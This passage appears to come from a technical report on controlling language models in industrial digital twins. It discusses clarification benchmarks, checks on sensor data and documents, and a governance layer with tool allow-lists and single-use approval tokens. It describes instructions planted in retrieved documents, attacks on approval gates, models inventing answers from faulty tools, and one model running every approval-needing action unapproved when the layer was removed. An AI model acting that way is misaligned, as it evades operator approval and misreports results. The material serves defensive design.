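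Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested stronger models on harder work. They took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each, for a total of 1,131. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous and 22% were contradictions. The models could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only if a question targeted one of the gaps. A model had to resolve every gap in a task to solve it.

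On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. With full information, it solved 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 39% when it had to ask for the missing details. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 86% to 5%. On the programming tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps. Newer models have since replaced these. Requiring every gap to be resolved is strict, but a missing line number would also have to be resolved in a plant.

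The most recent experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 48 computer tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, context or set of rules was ambiguous or missing. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information and runs its tools.

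| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Important context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear rules (they were ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so somebody will notice. When requests left out rules instead, the models finished just as many tasks as they did with full information, but every finished task broke a missing rule.

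The models also rarely asked about missing rules. Huang and colleagues did not answer the models' questions in this experiment, but estimated the effect of answering by assuming that a model that asked would then do as well as it did with full information. When rules were missing, the estimated success rate was only 3.2%, up from 0% without answers. Since the models succeeded on about three-quarters of fully specified tasks, they must have asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules.

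Blaming a model for breaking a rule that nobody gave it is a little unfair, since a new employee might do the same. Operators leave out what seems obvious to them, and the model probably won't prompt them for it. This suggests that permanent limits, such as the minimum throughput of a line, should be in software that applies to every request.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found a similar divide in conversations. Models wrote good questions about concrete gaps, such as a missing name, but were much less reliable when they had to infer what the user wanted.

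### Fixed rules and the model's own choice

Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, compared two ways of deciding when to ask the user for missing details. The task was to create a calendar event, which needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. Each request lacked between zero and four of these. In one version, a small IBM model decided whether to ask or go ahead. In the other, the model only judged whether all four fields were usable, and a fixed rule made the system ask if any wasn't. Sun ran each scenario ten times.

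| Missing fields | Success, model decides | Wasted attempts per run | Success, fixed rule | Wasted attempts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.35 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.20 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.20 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.90 | 100% | 0.10 |

With one field missing, the model that decided for itself always succeeded eventually, but on average it made more than one failed attempt first. The gap was widest when a request mentioned a field without giving a usable value, such as "Jack's usual slot", which the model often treated as an answer. Failed attempts matter more in a plant than in a calendar.

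A rule that forces the model to ask a question doesn't ensure that the question is useful. When Sun repeated the test with Llama 3 8B, the fixed rule succeeded in only 75% of cases with one missing field. The system had detected that the duration was missing, but the model asked what time the meeting should start. Success rose to 100% once Sun restricted the questions to the missing fields. For a fixed list of fields, writing the questions in advance would be even simpler.

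*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) reports a test of a system closer to a digital twin. The system takes requests to connect a new power source or consumer to an electricity grid and runs simulations to check whether the grid can cope. Each request must give the connection point, the power in megawatts and the type of equipment. At first, the system handled only 2 of 15 incomplete requests correctly, often because it filled in a default value and ran the simulation anyway. Shamseldein then tightened a rule that checks for missing fields before the language model sees the request, and the system handled all 15 correctly. Because the same kinds of case had prompted the change, one would hope for a perfect score on them.

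The rule made the system worse at handling other requests. It mishandled 5 of 16 complete requests and 2 of 4 edge cases, such as an invalid connection point, mostly because it asked users to confirm things they had already made clear. But leaving the choice to the model can have the same effect. In a small trial with GPT-4o, the model kept asking for confirmation of eight complete requests and ran none of the simulations.

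The model can score how much a request leaves open and ask the user for clarification if the score is above a threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where the request specifies everything, to 1, where critical details are missing. A score of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The prompt requires the model to ask when the score is above the threshold. In a plant, it would be safer for software to check the score and block the next step if it is too high, since the model might ignore the prompt. The threshold could also be lower for changes than for queries.

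Fixed rules are clearly better for anything a designer can list, such as required fields, valid lines and units. Only a model can detect most ambiguities, but the evidence above suggests that it will miss many of them, so the system also needs to restate the request. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, how often models asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. A buyer should therefore test the whole product, because results for the language model inside it may not carry over.

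### Valid structure, wrong meaning

Getting the model's output into the right structure is now largely a solved problem. Constrained decoding blocks any next piece of text that would break the required format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it increased five small models' rate of valid output from 79–93% to 100%. It can fix a number written as text, but not a misunderstood instruction.

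Requiring a fixed format may make errors harder to see. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports a test in which software forced small models to give only an answer in a fixed format. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, while correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The number of correct answers that software could use hardly changed, because without the constraint many correct answers were in a broken format. However, wrong answers in a valid format are harder to catch because, unlike badly formatted ones, they don't raise an error.

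Large models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from documents into a fixed structure. Nearly all the output had a valid structure, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was ordinary text. The scoring was strict, with "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and the researchers' company has a model in the ranking. Still, no reasonable adjustment would make the values as accurate as the structure.

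In Ko and Lin's study, all 12 outputs that had a structural check passed it, while 13 of 27 cases failed the semantic check. These figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't measure how often a well-formed output is wrong. A separate comparison of three models gives better evidence. Each model translated the same request three times. The request set a throughput target for line 1 and asked for a simulation of all four lines. All nine outputs had a valid structure, but seven had the wrong meaning. Gemma applied the target to all four lines every time. Llama 3.1 8B asked an unnecessary question every time, which is a much less serious failure. Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, was right twice but took about 30 seconds per output, compared with four for Gemma.

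The request about scissors shows how far a wrong meaning can travel:

1. The operator asked line 1 to sort everything except scissors first.
2. The structured version contained the rule "first come, first served". This is a perfectly normal priority rule, and the checks before simulation did not stop it.
3. The simulation ran for 129 seconds and reported no deviations from the priority rule, because it was comparing the robots with the wrong rule.
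4. The system rejected the strategy because throughput was too low.

The rejection was unrelated to the mistake. If line 1 had been slightly faster, the operator could have received a recommendation and evidence that the robots had followed the priority rule perfectly.

Such errors may occur when a field has no option for what the operator wants. If the list of priority rules has no "everything except" option, a model that has to fill the field will choose a different rule. Designers should therefore include an "other" option that stops the workflow and prompts the operator to clarify the request.

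The main safeguard is to restate the request and ask the operator to confirm it. In this case the operator would see "You asked: non-scissors instruments first. Line 1 will use: first come, first served." Fixed software should write the second sentence from the fields, because a language model might repeat the operator's words even if the fields contained something else. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers of grid studies examine the original text, the extracted assumptions and the actual case together.

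The restatement should also come from the final version that the simulator will run. Ko and Lin's workflow already has a step where the operator confirms the requirement, but the wrong rule still reached simulation. The rule may have changed after that step, or the operator may have missed the error. Ko and Lin recommend comparing the priority rule, lines and instruments across the original request, the structured version and the simulation settings. Software can do part of this comparison. For example, it can stop the run if the request mentions one line and the settings change four, without analyzing the rest of the request.

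*EnvTrace* (2025) describes a check that also covers the effects of generated code. At a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments, a scientist types a request and a language model writes code to control the instruments. The scientist can edit the code and run it on a simulated instrument. A second language model then compares the request with the code and with the settings that changed in the simulation. This could catch an error that is hard to see in the code, but the second model may misread the request in the same way as the first, so the scientist should still review the changes.

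A restatement takes perhaps five seconds to read, while a pointless simulation takes more than two minutes. The studies above do not measure how often operators notice a wrong restatement. To keep operators reading restatements, the system could highlight only what will change and skip the restatement for simple queries, where a wrong answer does less harm.

### Clear requests based on a false belief

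A request can pass all six checks and still be a mistake. Suppose an operator types "raise line 2's target to 90 instruments an hour", believing the target is 80, but a colleague set it to 95 that morning. The request is complete, valid and clear, but carrying it out would slow the line.

The twin can expose some of these errors because it holds the current state of the plant.

| What the operator believes | What is true | Can a check against the twin find it? |
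|---|---|---|
| Line 2's target is 80 | It is 95 | Yes, if the request gives the old value or a direction such as "raise" |
| The fault on line 3 is cleared | It is still active | Yes, if the twin receives fault signals |
| The urgent instruments are on line 1 | They are on line 4 | Yes, if the twin tracks instruments |
| The operation is at 14:00 | The hospital moved it to 10:00 | Only if the twin has the hospital's schedule |
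| Line 2 is slow because of its camera | The gripper is worn | Usually not, since the twin would need to diagnose the cause |
| The belt is empty | A tray is stuck where there is no sensor | No |

The check works better if the request states what the operator believes about the plant. A form could ask for the old value as well as the new one ("from 80 to 90") and stop the change if the old value is wrong. The reason that Ko and Lin require for every change could serve the same purpose. If the operator writes "the fault is cleared", software can check whether it is. None of Ko and Lin's eight invalid inputs contained a false belief about the plant, so their 87.5% interception rate does not cover this kind of error.

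Access to the current state also helps the model notice gaps. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written task, without access to the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Detection of contradictions fell least, since they are often visible in the text.

But access alone is not enough. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied agents in simulated environments that held on to a belief, such as one about whether they had picked up an object, after their observations had contradicted it. Ordinary software should therefore compare the request with the twin's state wherever the belief is a specific value. It should repeat the check just before any change takes effect, because Ko and Lin's process took ten minutes on average and a line can stop in that time.

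If the request conflicts with the twin's data, the system should show the operator the current value and when the twin last received it, then ask how to proceed. It should not assume that the operator is wrong, because the operator may be standing next to line 3 and see that it is running. In that case, the fault signal needs checking.

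## Checking the measurements and documents the model reads

When a digital twin's data conflicts with an operator's account of whether line 3 is running, the twin may be wrong. Sensors drift, freeze and lose their connection, and the manual the language model reads may be out of date. Checking the operator's request doesn't detect these problems, so ordinary software should also check the measurements and documents before the language model reads them.

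### Why the model needs help to spot bad data

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers planted faults in tools used by six language models and ran 1,920 trials. The models treated an error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but they treated a wrong value in the right format as a problem in only 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling the models to check after every call did not close the gap between error messages and wrong values. This matters for a digital twin because a drifting sensor returns wrong values without an error message.

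*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, invented answer. These failures began when the model first read the faulty data and accepted it, so checking the data afterward may be too late.

Models can also put too much weight on what the operator says. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four open models sensor data and a contradictory claim from the user, such as motion readings that indicated walking and a claim to be sitting. When the sensor data were raw motion figures, the models accepted the user's claim in 90–100% of cases. When the data were labelled health readings next to the person's normal values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, they accepted the claim in at most 15% of cases. However, in 30–83% of the health cases they chose an answer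 that neither source supported.

Part of the problem was that the models could hardly read the data. Even without a user claim, two of them scored only 28.6% and 40.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. Putting the motion data into words helped a little, but accuracy on those conflicts stayed at 15% or below. The models were small (4 to 35 billion parameters), though plants that keep their data on site use models of about this size.

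Software should therefore interpret the sensor data and give the model the result. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a control system in which conventional statistical software monitors the signals, and the language model that plans the recovery receives a named fault.

### Seven checks on live data

| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A sensor that has stopped sending | A sensor that keeps sending wrong values | Mark the value as missing; estimate it if the gap is short |
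| Age | A reading too old to use | An old value that a server resends with a new timestamp | Flag, or block if the quantity changes quickly |
| Units | Fahrenheit where the twin expects Celsius | A sensor with the wrong unit on its label | Convert if the unit is certain; otherwise block |
| Permitted range | A water level of minus 3 m | Any wrong value inside the range | Block the value, but keep a record of it |
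| Rate of change | A sudden spike, or a value that has stopped moving | Slow drift | Flag, and look for other evidence |
| Agreement between sensors | One of two thermometers drifting | Both drifting together | Flag, and block actions that depend on the value |
| Physical balance | Readings that cannot all be true | Errors that cancel out | Flag, and block actions that depend on the values |

Official guidance supports most of this in general terms. In the NIST report *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) warn that cheap networked sensors may produce untrustworthy data. They say that trust in a twin depends partly on accurate timestamps. They also suggest testing the data that enter and leave each twin, so that a bad value in one doesn't spread to the next. The limits have to come from people who know the plant.

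Fixed rules can easily find most unit errors if each value is recorded with its unit. In *A Multi-Viewpoint Modeling Framework for Digital Twin Integration and Reuse*, Soveizi, Kopp and colleagues (2026) sensibly divide the work between rules, which compare units and data formats, and a language model, which looks for assumptions that nobody wrote in a form software can test.

The age limit should depend on how fast the quantity changes. If a tank fills at 1.5 m an hour, a ten-minute-old level reading is off by 25 cm, while a cold-store temperature of the same age is probably fine. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, had a simulated robot arm work from positions that were half a second old and 2.5 cm off. The gripper could tolerate the error, whether a language model or a fixed script planned the movement. Joy planned to test delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation stored only half a second of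 history, so longer delays remain untested.

Checks on range and rate of change can flag a real emergency as a sensor fault. When a pipe bursts, for example, the pressure collapses within seconds. Discarding that reading would hide the burst, so the software should show the operator any readings it rejects. An emergency can also damage the sensors. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives the example of fusion experiments, where heat and electromagnetic disturbances degrade sensors just before the plasma is suddenly lost. Yet almost every published evaluation of models in that field assumes complete, clean data.

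If two sensors give different readings, one is wrong, but the software can't determine which. A third sensor can show which, unless two of the three share a fault such as a bad power supply. The twin can also predict what a sensor should read. *AgenticTwin* used this method on 34,991 sets of weather readings, a fifth of which the researchers kept for testing. They added spikes, slow drift, frozen values and old data replayed as new. A small neural network compared each reading with the twin's prediction. It found 95% of the faults when they came one at a time and 90% when several came together, with almost no false alarms. However, the test faults followed the same formulas as the training faults, and faults in real sensors are unlikely to do so.

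### Missing values and zeros

Some software fills empty fields with zero, so a missing reading looks like a real measurement. Suppose two thermometers in an oven read 80 °C and 82 °C and a third has lost its connection. The average of the two working sensors is 81 °C. If the software records the missing reading as zero, the average drops to 54 °C, and the language model may propose more heat for an oven that is already hot enough.

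A range check often won't catch a missing reading recorded as zero, because zero may be a valid value, such as the level of an empty tank or the flow through a closed valve. The software should keep the field, mark it as missing, and give the time of the last good reading. If it removes the field, the model may fail to detect the gap or may supply a likely number.

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) followed this rule in a simulation of four buildings. The controller increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million (ppm). If a dead sensor's missing reading counted as zero, the controller would treat the air in a crowded room as impossibly clean and leave the extra ventilation off.

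### When to block, flag or estimate

The response should depend on what the value is for. If an action or a safety limit depends on it and there is no independent replacement, the software should block the action. If the operator only wants yesterday's output and one hour is missing, a total with a note about the gap is more useful than a refusal. An estimate is reasonable for a short gap in something that changes slowly. It should carry a label and an error margin, and expire after a set time, because an estimate that was good for five minutes may be useless after an hour.

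Saad Saoud's simulation gives some idea of how much bad data matters. It compared a controller that used the sensors with one that knew the true carbon dioxide level. When a reading was missing, the sensor-based controller continued its previous action.

| Condition | Decisions that differed from the fully informed controller |
|---|---|
| Normal drift, under 1% of readings missing | 2.59% |
| Normal drift, 20% of readings missing | 3.89% |
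| Eight times normal drift, 1% missing | 7.00% |
| Normal conditions, with smoothed readings | 6.31% |

Smoothing the readings made the controller's decisions worse. Taking the median of the last three readings removed noise, but it also made the controller react late because its input now depended on about 30 minutes of past data. Still, air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in any of the four conditions, because the air in a room changes slowly and unnecessary ventilation roughly balanced missed ventilation.

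This is little reassurance, because the simulation had no language model and did not represent a real building. Its sensor errors varied around zero, whereas a sensor that always reads 200 ppm too low would delay ventilation every time. Saad Saoud calls that an important next test. The study also can't show whether the range check works. The controller was set to reject readings outside 380–5,000 ppm, but the simulation limited sensor readings to that same range.

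Measuring changed decisions is still a good idea, and a plant could do it with its own twin. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) recommends testing with noise, delays and missing data, and reporting how far errors spread, how long the system takes to recover and what it falls back on.

### A tank whose readings do not add up

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 m². The inflow meter reads 12 m³/h, the outflow meter reads 9 m³/h, and the level sensor shows the water rising by 0.2 m/h.

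- Expected rise: (12 − 9) ÷ 2 = 1.5 m/h
- Water that the measured rise accounts for: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 m³/h
- Water unaccounted for: 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 m³/h

Every reading is recent, complete, in the right unit and within its permitted range. Only the physical balance reveals a problem.

Small mismatches are normal, so the software needs a tolerance. If each flow meter is accurate to 2% and the measured rise to 0.05 m/h, the errors could add up to 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.52 m³/h at worst. The gap here is five times that. Several things could explain it:

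| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The inflow meter reads too high | The real inflow is 9.4 m³/h |
| The outflow meter reads too low | The real outflow is 11.6 m³/h |
| The level sensor is wrong | The water is really rising by 1.5 m/h |
| There is a leak or an open drain | 2.6 m³/h is leaving without passing the outflow meter |
| The twin has the wrong dimensions | The base is 15 m², not 2 m² |

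A combination is also possible. The last explanation is an error in the twin, and anyone with a tape measure can rule it out. The software should give the language model the calculation, the verdict and what it may do next:

```
Tank 4 water balance: FAILED at 14:10
Inflow 12 m³/h, outflow 9 m³/h (10-minute averages)
Level rise: expected 1.5 m/h, measured 0.2 m/h
Unexplained: 2.6 m³/h (normal error: up to 0.52 m³/h)
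Cause: unknown (wrong reading, leak or wrong tank data)
Do not give a fill time or propose a valve change.
Next step: ask the operator to measure the level by hand.
```

The model should not report a leak, even though a leak is a convincing explanation. Nor should it trust the two flow meters over the level sensor just because there are two of them, since they measure different flows and neither confirms the other. Averaging the two rates would be worse, because it would give 0.85 m/h, which no instrument measured and none of the five explanations supports.

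If the tank has 1.5 m of space left, the flow meter readings imply that it will be full in one hour, while the level sensor readings imply seven and a half hours. Until someone finds the cause of the disagreement, operators should prepare for an overflow within the hour and check the floor for water.

Measuring the level by hand twice, ten minutes apart, would help identify the fault. A rise of 25 cm means the level sensor is wrong. A rise of about 3 cm means the sensor is right, so either a flow meter is wrong or water is escaping. The operator can then close both valves, if that is safe, and see whether the level falls.

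The balance can miss a leak in two ways. A leak of 0.5 m³/h would fall within the tolerance and pass the check, yet lose 12 m³ a day. A leak would also go unnoticed if the outflow meter failed and the software estimated the outflow from the other two readings, because the estimate would be 11.6 m³/h and the balance would hold exactly, whether or not there was a leak. The software should therefore never check the balance using a value it calculated from that balance.

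### Warnings that the model mentions and ignores

A language model needs more than a warning when a value is suspect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested language models on faulty tool results with warnings attached. The models noticed the warnings, and many mentioned them and lowered their stated confidence, but they usually gave a number anyway. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Every digital twin with a language model should include such an instruction, which takes almost no effort to add.

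The researchers then used software to enforce checks on every tool result and recheck any that failed. At a 25% fault rate, the system answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Without the safeguard, or with advice alone, about 24.6% of answers were wrong. In 100 tasks, the safeguard would leave about two wrong answers and 33 tasks without an answer. That is a good trade-off for controlling a valve, but the unanswered tasks would frustrate someone who only wants a weekly report.

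Rechecking helps only if the fault doesn't also affect the second reading. The tests in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) account for this by sometimes corrupting the repeated result too. In a plant, reading the same tag from the same server again may return the same wrong value.

Descriptions of typical sensor faults may help the model explain what it receives. In *AgenticTwin*, giving models these descriptions raised the average similarity between 15 models' diagnoses and the reference answers from 0.69 to 0.84. But another language model wrote the reference answers using the same descriptions, so some of the gain probably comes from shared wording. The test did not measure whether operators made better decisions.

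### Old, conflicting and missing documents

Suppose the 2023 manual gives the tank's maximum level as 3.0 m, but the plant lowered the limit to 2.4 m this year after repairing a weld. If the language model retrieves the old page, it can quote the old limit accurately, give the page number and still cause an accident. Retrieving the old page is quite likely, because search software usually ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and two revisions of one page match almost equally well.

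A register should list each document's version, approval date, owner and the equipment it covers. The search should then include only approved, current documents for the right equipment. Choosing the newest file is not enough, because it may be a draft or belong to another tank. Soveizi and colleagues point out that people who build twins often record the origin and validation status of their models and data only informally, so someone will probably have to build the register first.

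Even current documents can conflict. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that irrelevant or conflicting retrieved text can confuse the model, and that a wrong answer may then mislead maintenance staff. If two procedures differ on whether to close the inlet or the outlet first, the model must not blend them or pick the one that reads better. The system should show both passages, name their owners and hold any action that depends on the order. If the documents disagree only on a simple maximum, the system can apply the lower figure until the conflict is resolved.

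Sometimes the documents don't contain the answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received 100 questions with no supporting evidence and answered all of them. When instructed to abstain without evidence, it abstained every time. The test contained no questions that the model should have answered, so a model that refused everything would also have scored 100%. A plant should test the model on questions with and without answers in the documents, to check that it says "The manual does not give a maximum level" only when that is true.

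A document may also come from an unknown source, such as a file that a contractor left on a shared drive. For each approved document, the plant can store a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Voas and colleagues suggest the same protection for the files that define a twin. A matching hash shows that the file is the approved one, but not that its contents are correct or that the approver read them.

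### Instructions inside retrieved text

Retrieved text may contain instructions as well as facts, and a manual consists largely of instructions. Most are harmless, such as telling a technician to "open the drain valve before removing the pump." But a language model receives the manual and the operator's request as one stream of text, so it may act on an instruction in the manual when the operator only asked a question. Someone could also deliberately place instructions in a document to make the model do something the operator never requested.

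The system should therefore handle all retrieved text as data. The model can look up the maximum level in a document, but the document can't authorise an action, change a limit or give the model access to another tool. The same applies to alarm comments, maintenance logs and emails, which many people can write.

Marking the retrieved passages and telling the model not to obey them is worth doing, but the model may obey them anyway. Filtering out commands would remove most of the manual. Software outside the model should therefore check each proposed action against the operator's request and permissions, and ignore any statement in a document that the action is allowed. Voas and colleagues recommend basing a twin's security plan on zero trust, where each part protects itself against all the others. They were writing about digital twins in general, but the principle fits retrieved text well.

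### False data that agree with each other

False data can pass all seven checks. For example, suppose a technician calibrated both of the tank's flow meters against the same faulty reference, so each reads 2 m³/h too high. The meters show an inflow of 12 m³/h and an outflow of 9 m³/h, while the real flows are 10 and 7. The difference is still 3 m³/h, which matches the water's rise of 1.5 m/h, so the balance holds even though the inflow reading is a fifth too high.

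An attacker could produce the same effect on purpose. A twin collects measurements in one place, and Voas and colleagues warn that someone who controls the twin could operate the equipment while showing the operator false information. The readings would agree with each other because the attacker had written them all. Hashes and encryption protect data on the way from the sensor, but they don't help if the sensor is wrong or the attacker is already inside the twin.

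Voas and colleagues mention a defence in which more than one twin of the same object is built independently and the twins are compared. This guards against a mistake in one twin, but not against bad data from sensors they share. For the few values where an error could injure someone, the plant needs a separate instrument that someone goes and reads in person, such as a sight glass on the side of a tank.

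## Limiting what the model can do and report

Even when the request is clear and the data are good, a language model may choose the wrong tool, start a process that nobody approved, or report a number that no calculation produced. Instructions against these mistakes work only if the model follows them, so ordinary software that the model cannot bypass should enforce the limits.

The prototype for the Greek transmission grid is a useful example because its designers tested each limit separately. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos describe it in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They put a program called the governance layer between the language model and the twin. It enforces four rules:

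- Only tools on a fixed list can run.
- Each request has a maximum number of steps.
- No side-effect action runs until the operator approves it.
- Every number in an answer comes from the twin's results or from the checked details of the request.

The model chooses the tools, fills in their arguments (details such as a line or a time) and explains the results. It does no calculations itself.

### One request from start to finish

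Suppose an operator types "Simulate the loss of lines 12 and 31 at 19:00 yesterday". The model must reply with either a tool call or a final answer. The layer reads the reply as data and never runs it as code, so a reply in any other form has no effect.

The layer first checks whether the tool is on its list. The list has nine tools: two find and fetch measurements, two handle notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. The simplest protection in the design is to leave dangerous tools off this list. None of the nine opens a switch or changes the output of a power station, so the model can't do either, whatever an attacker persuades it to write.

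Next, the layer checks the arguments and rejects a line that doesn't exist or a date such as 31 February. The check is structural, so it would accept a call that named only line 12.

Simulating the loss of a line is one of three side-effect actions on the list, along with the two forecasts, because each starts a process. The approval gate therefore holds the call while the dashboard shows the operator the model's proposal, which the operator has to confirm in the approval prompt. Typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat doesn't approve the call, so the model can't mistake a casual remark for permission.

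The twin then calculates how power would flow without the two lines. If a measurement is missing, the software leaves it marked as missing and reports that the starting conditions are incomplete. If the calculation fails to reach a solution, the software reports the result as "unavailable". A failed calculation finds no overloaded lines, so reporting "0 overloads" would look like a safe result.

After each tool result, the model can call another tool or answer. The default limit is five steps, and the layer blocks repeats of the same call within a request. When the steps run out, the model has to answer with the results it has. The step limit doesn't cap running time, so slow tools also need time limits.

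The layer then fills in the numbers. It gives the model each result with a label, and the model has to use the label instead of typing the number. With invented figures, it might look like this:

```
Results from the twin:  F1 = 2 overloaded lines at 19:00
                        F2 = 118% load on line 8 at 19:00
Draft from the model:   The outage causes [F1]. The worst case is [F2].
Text on the screen:     The outage causes 2 overloaded lines at 19:00.
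                        The worst case is 118% load on line 8 at 19:00.
```

If the draft contains a typed number or an unknown label, the layer withholds the draft and shows a standard summary of the results instead. Each answer also ends with a list of the values it used, with their units and times, and a line naming the tool and its arguments.

Finally, the log keeps every tool call, blocked request, approval and answer, along with the raw results. Mylonas and colleagues used this log to check the four rules, since it is much better evidence than the model's own account of what it did.

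### When half of the data are missing

Requests for measurements go through an additional check. The layer calculates how many readings the requested period should contain and counts how many are present. If fewer than half are present, it replaces the answer with a message about the missing data. It also reports repeated timestamps, readings from outside the period and values that aren't valid numbers.

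A day of hourly readings should have 24 values, so the layer blocks an answer based on 11 and allows one based on 12, with a warning if it has flagged the data as incomplete. This threshold is low for some questions. If all 12 readings come from before noon, the reported "highest load of the day" may miss an evening peak. Setting the threshold by question would be safer, because a maximum needs almost every reading, while a rough average allows more gaps if they are spread over the day.

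### Why an approval works only once

When the model proposes a side-effect action, the layer creates a token, a code that stands for one possible approval. Each restriction on the token prevents a different problem.

| Restriction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| It works once | A double click runs the action twice |
| It belongs to one user | Someone without permission uses a colleague's approval |
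| It belongs to one session | An approval from one investigation starts an action in another |
| It covers one tool | Permission to run a forecast starts a simulation |
| It covers exact arguments | The operator approves line 12 and the software uses line 13 |
| It expires, by default after five minutes | Someone finds an old prompt and approves it after conditions have changed |

Two copies of an approval could also arrive at the same moment. The layer checks the token and marks it as used in a single operation, so only one copy can succeed.

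Banks use a similar method. The payment rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* require a code specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code has to cover the total and every payee. An approval to simulate the loss of two lines should likewise name both lines.

In *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what AI agents may do, a failed call still uses up its permit, so the operator has to approve a second attempt. The extra approval is a small burden, and the default is sensible because a tool may report an error after it has already completed the action, in which case an automatic retry could repeat it.

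The Greek token is not tied to the state of the grid. This hardly matters when the action simulates yesterday evening. If the action opened a switch, however, a last check of the grid's current state would be essential, because another line could fail within the five minutes.

### What happened in 2,006 runs

The test had 118 tasks. Of these, 62 were ordinary requests for data, simulations or several steps in sequence, and 12 needed approval. Another 12 were malformed, 10 asked for missing data, 8 involved a broken service, and 14 were attacks. The main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, did every task five times, making 590 runs. In a separate study, four models including Mistral-Nemo did every task three times, making 1,416 runs.

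All four rules held in every run. The main model completed its task in 93.7% of the 590 runs, or 94.4% after two of the researchers reviewed five unclear answers. The table shows results from the separate study.

| Model | Right tool and main arguments | Task success | Runs that kept every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 96.8% | 94.1% | 354 of 354 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 93.5% | 89.8% | 354 of 354 |
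| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.7% | 92.4% | 354 of 354 |
| Command-R 35B | 94.6% | 91.0% | 354 of 354 |

The smallest model probably came first because the researchers developed their instructions with it. When its output was made more random, it chose the right tool 91.9% of the time, down from 96.8%, but the rules still held. So an operator could replace the model without trusting the new one to follow the rules, but would need to test the new model's answers.

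The attacks tested the rules to some extent. In the 590 runs, the main model proposed a forbidden tool 15 times, and the layer blocked it each time. Other attacks relied on claims of special authority, reused approvals or instructions hidden in the descriptions of grid equipment. But the 14 tasks covered 12 kinds of attack, so most kinds had only one example, and nobody adapted an attack after it failed.

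### The same model without the layer

Mylonas and colleagues also ran the main model without the layer, and all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead unapproved. This confirms that the model would not have stopped by itself, but the result is less serious than it sounds. Removing the layer left nothing else to stop the model, and the actions were simulations and forecasts, so no equipment could move.

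Only 107 of 273 answers (39.2%) had numbers that the evidence fully supported. On ordinary requests, the model usually fetched the right data but reported them badly. It chose the right tool almost as often as before (95.2% against 96.8%), but its task success fell from 92.5% to 47.3%.

A limit can therefore make a system more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different test, where small programs checked each of the model's actions before it ran and blocked bad database changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

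In another comparison, the researchers kept the layer but replaced the language model with a fixed program that matched words in the request to tools. The program followed every rule and succeeded on 77.4% of ordinary requests. It failed all 12 tasks with several steps because it could take only one. It succeeded on 48 of the other 50 (96%), while the language model succeeded in about 94% of its runs on those tasks. The researchers wrote the requests from templates, which suits a program with a fixed vocabulary, and real operators would phrase things less predictably. Still, a control room that mostly needs simple lookups may not require a language model for them.

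### Removing one protection at a time

The researchers then switched off one control at a time and repeated the tasks that depended on it.

| Control switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Argument checks | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
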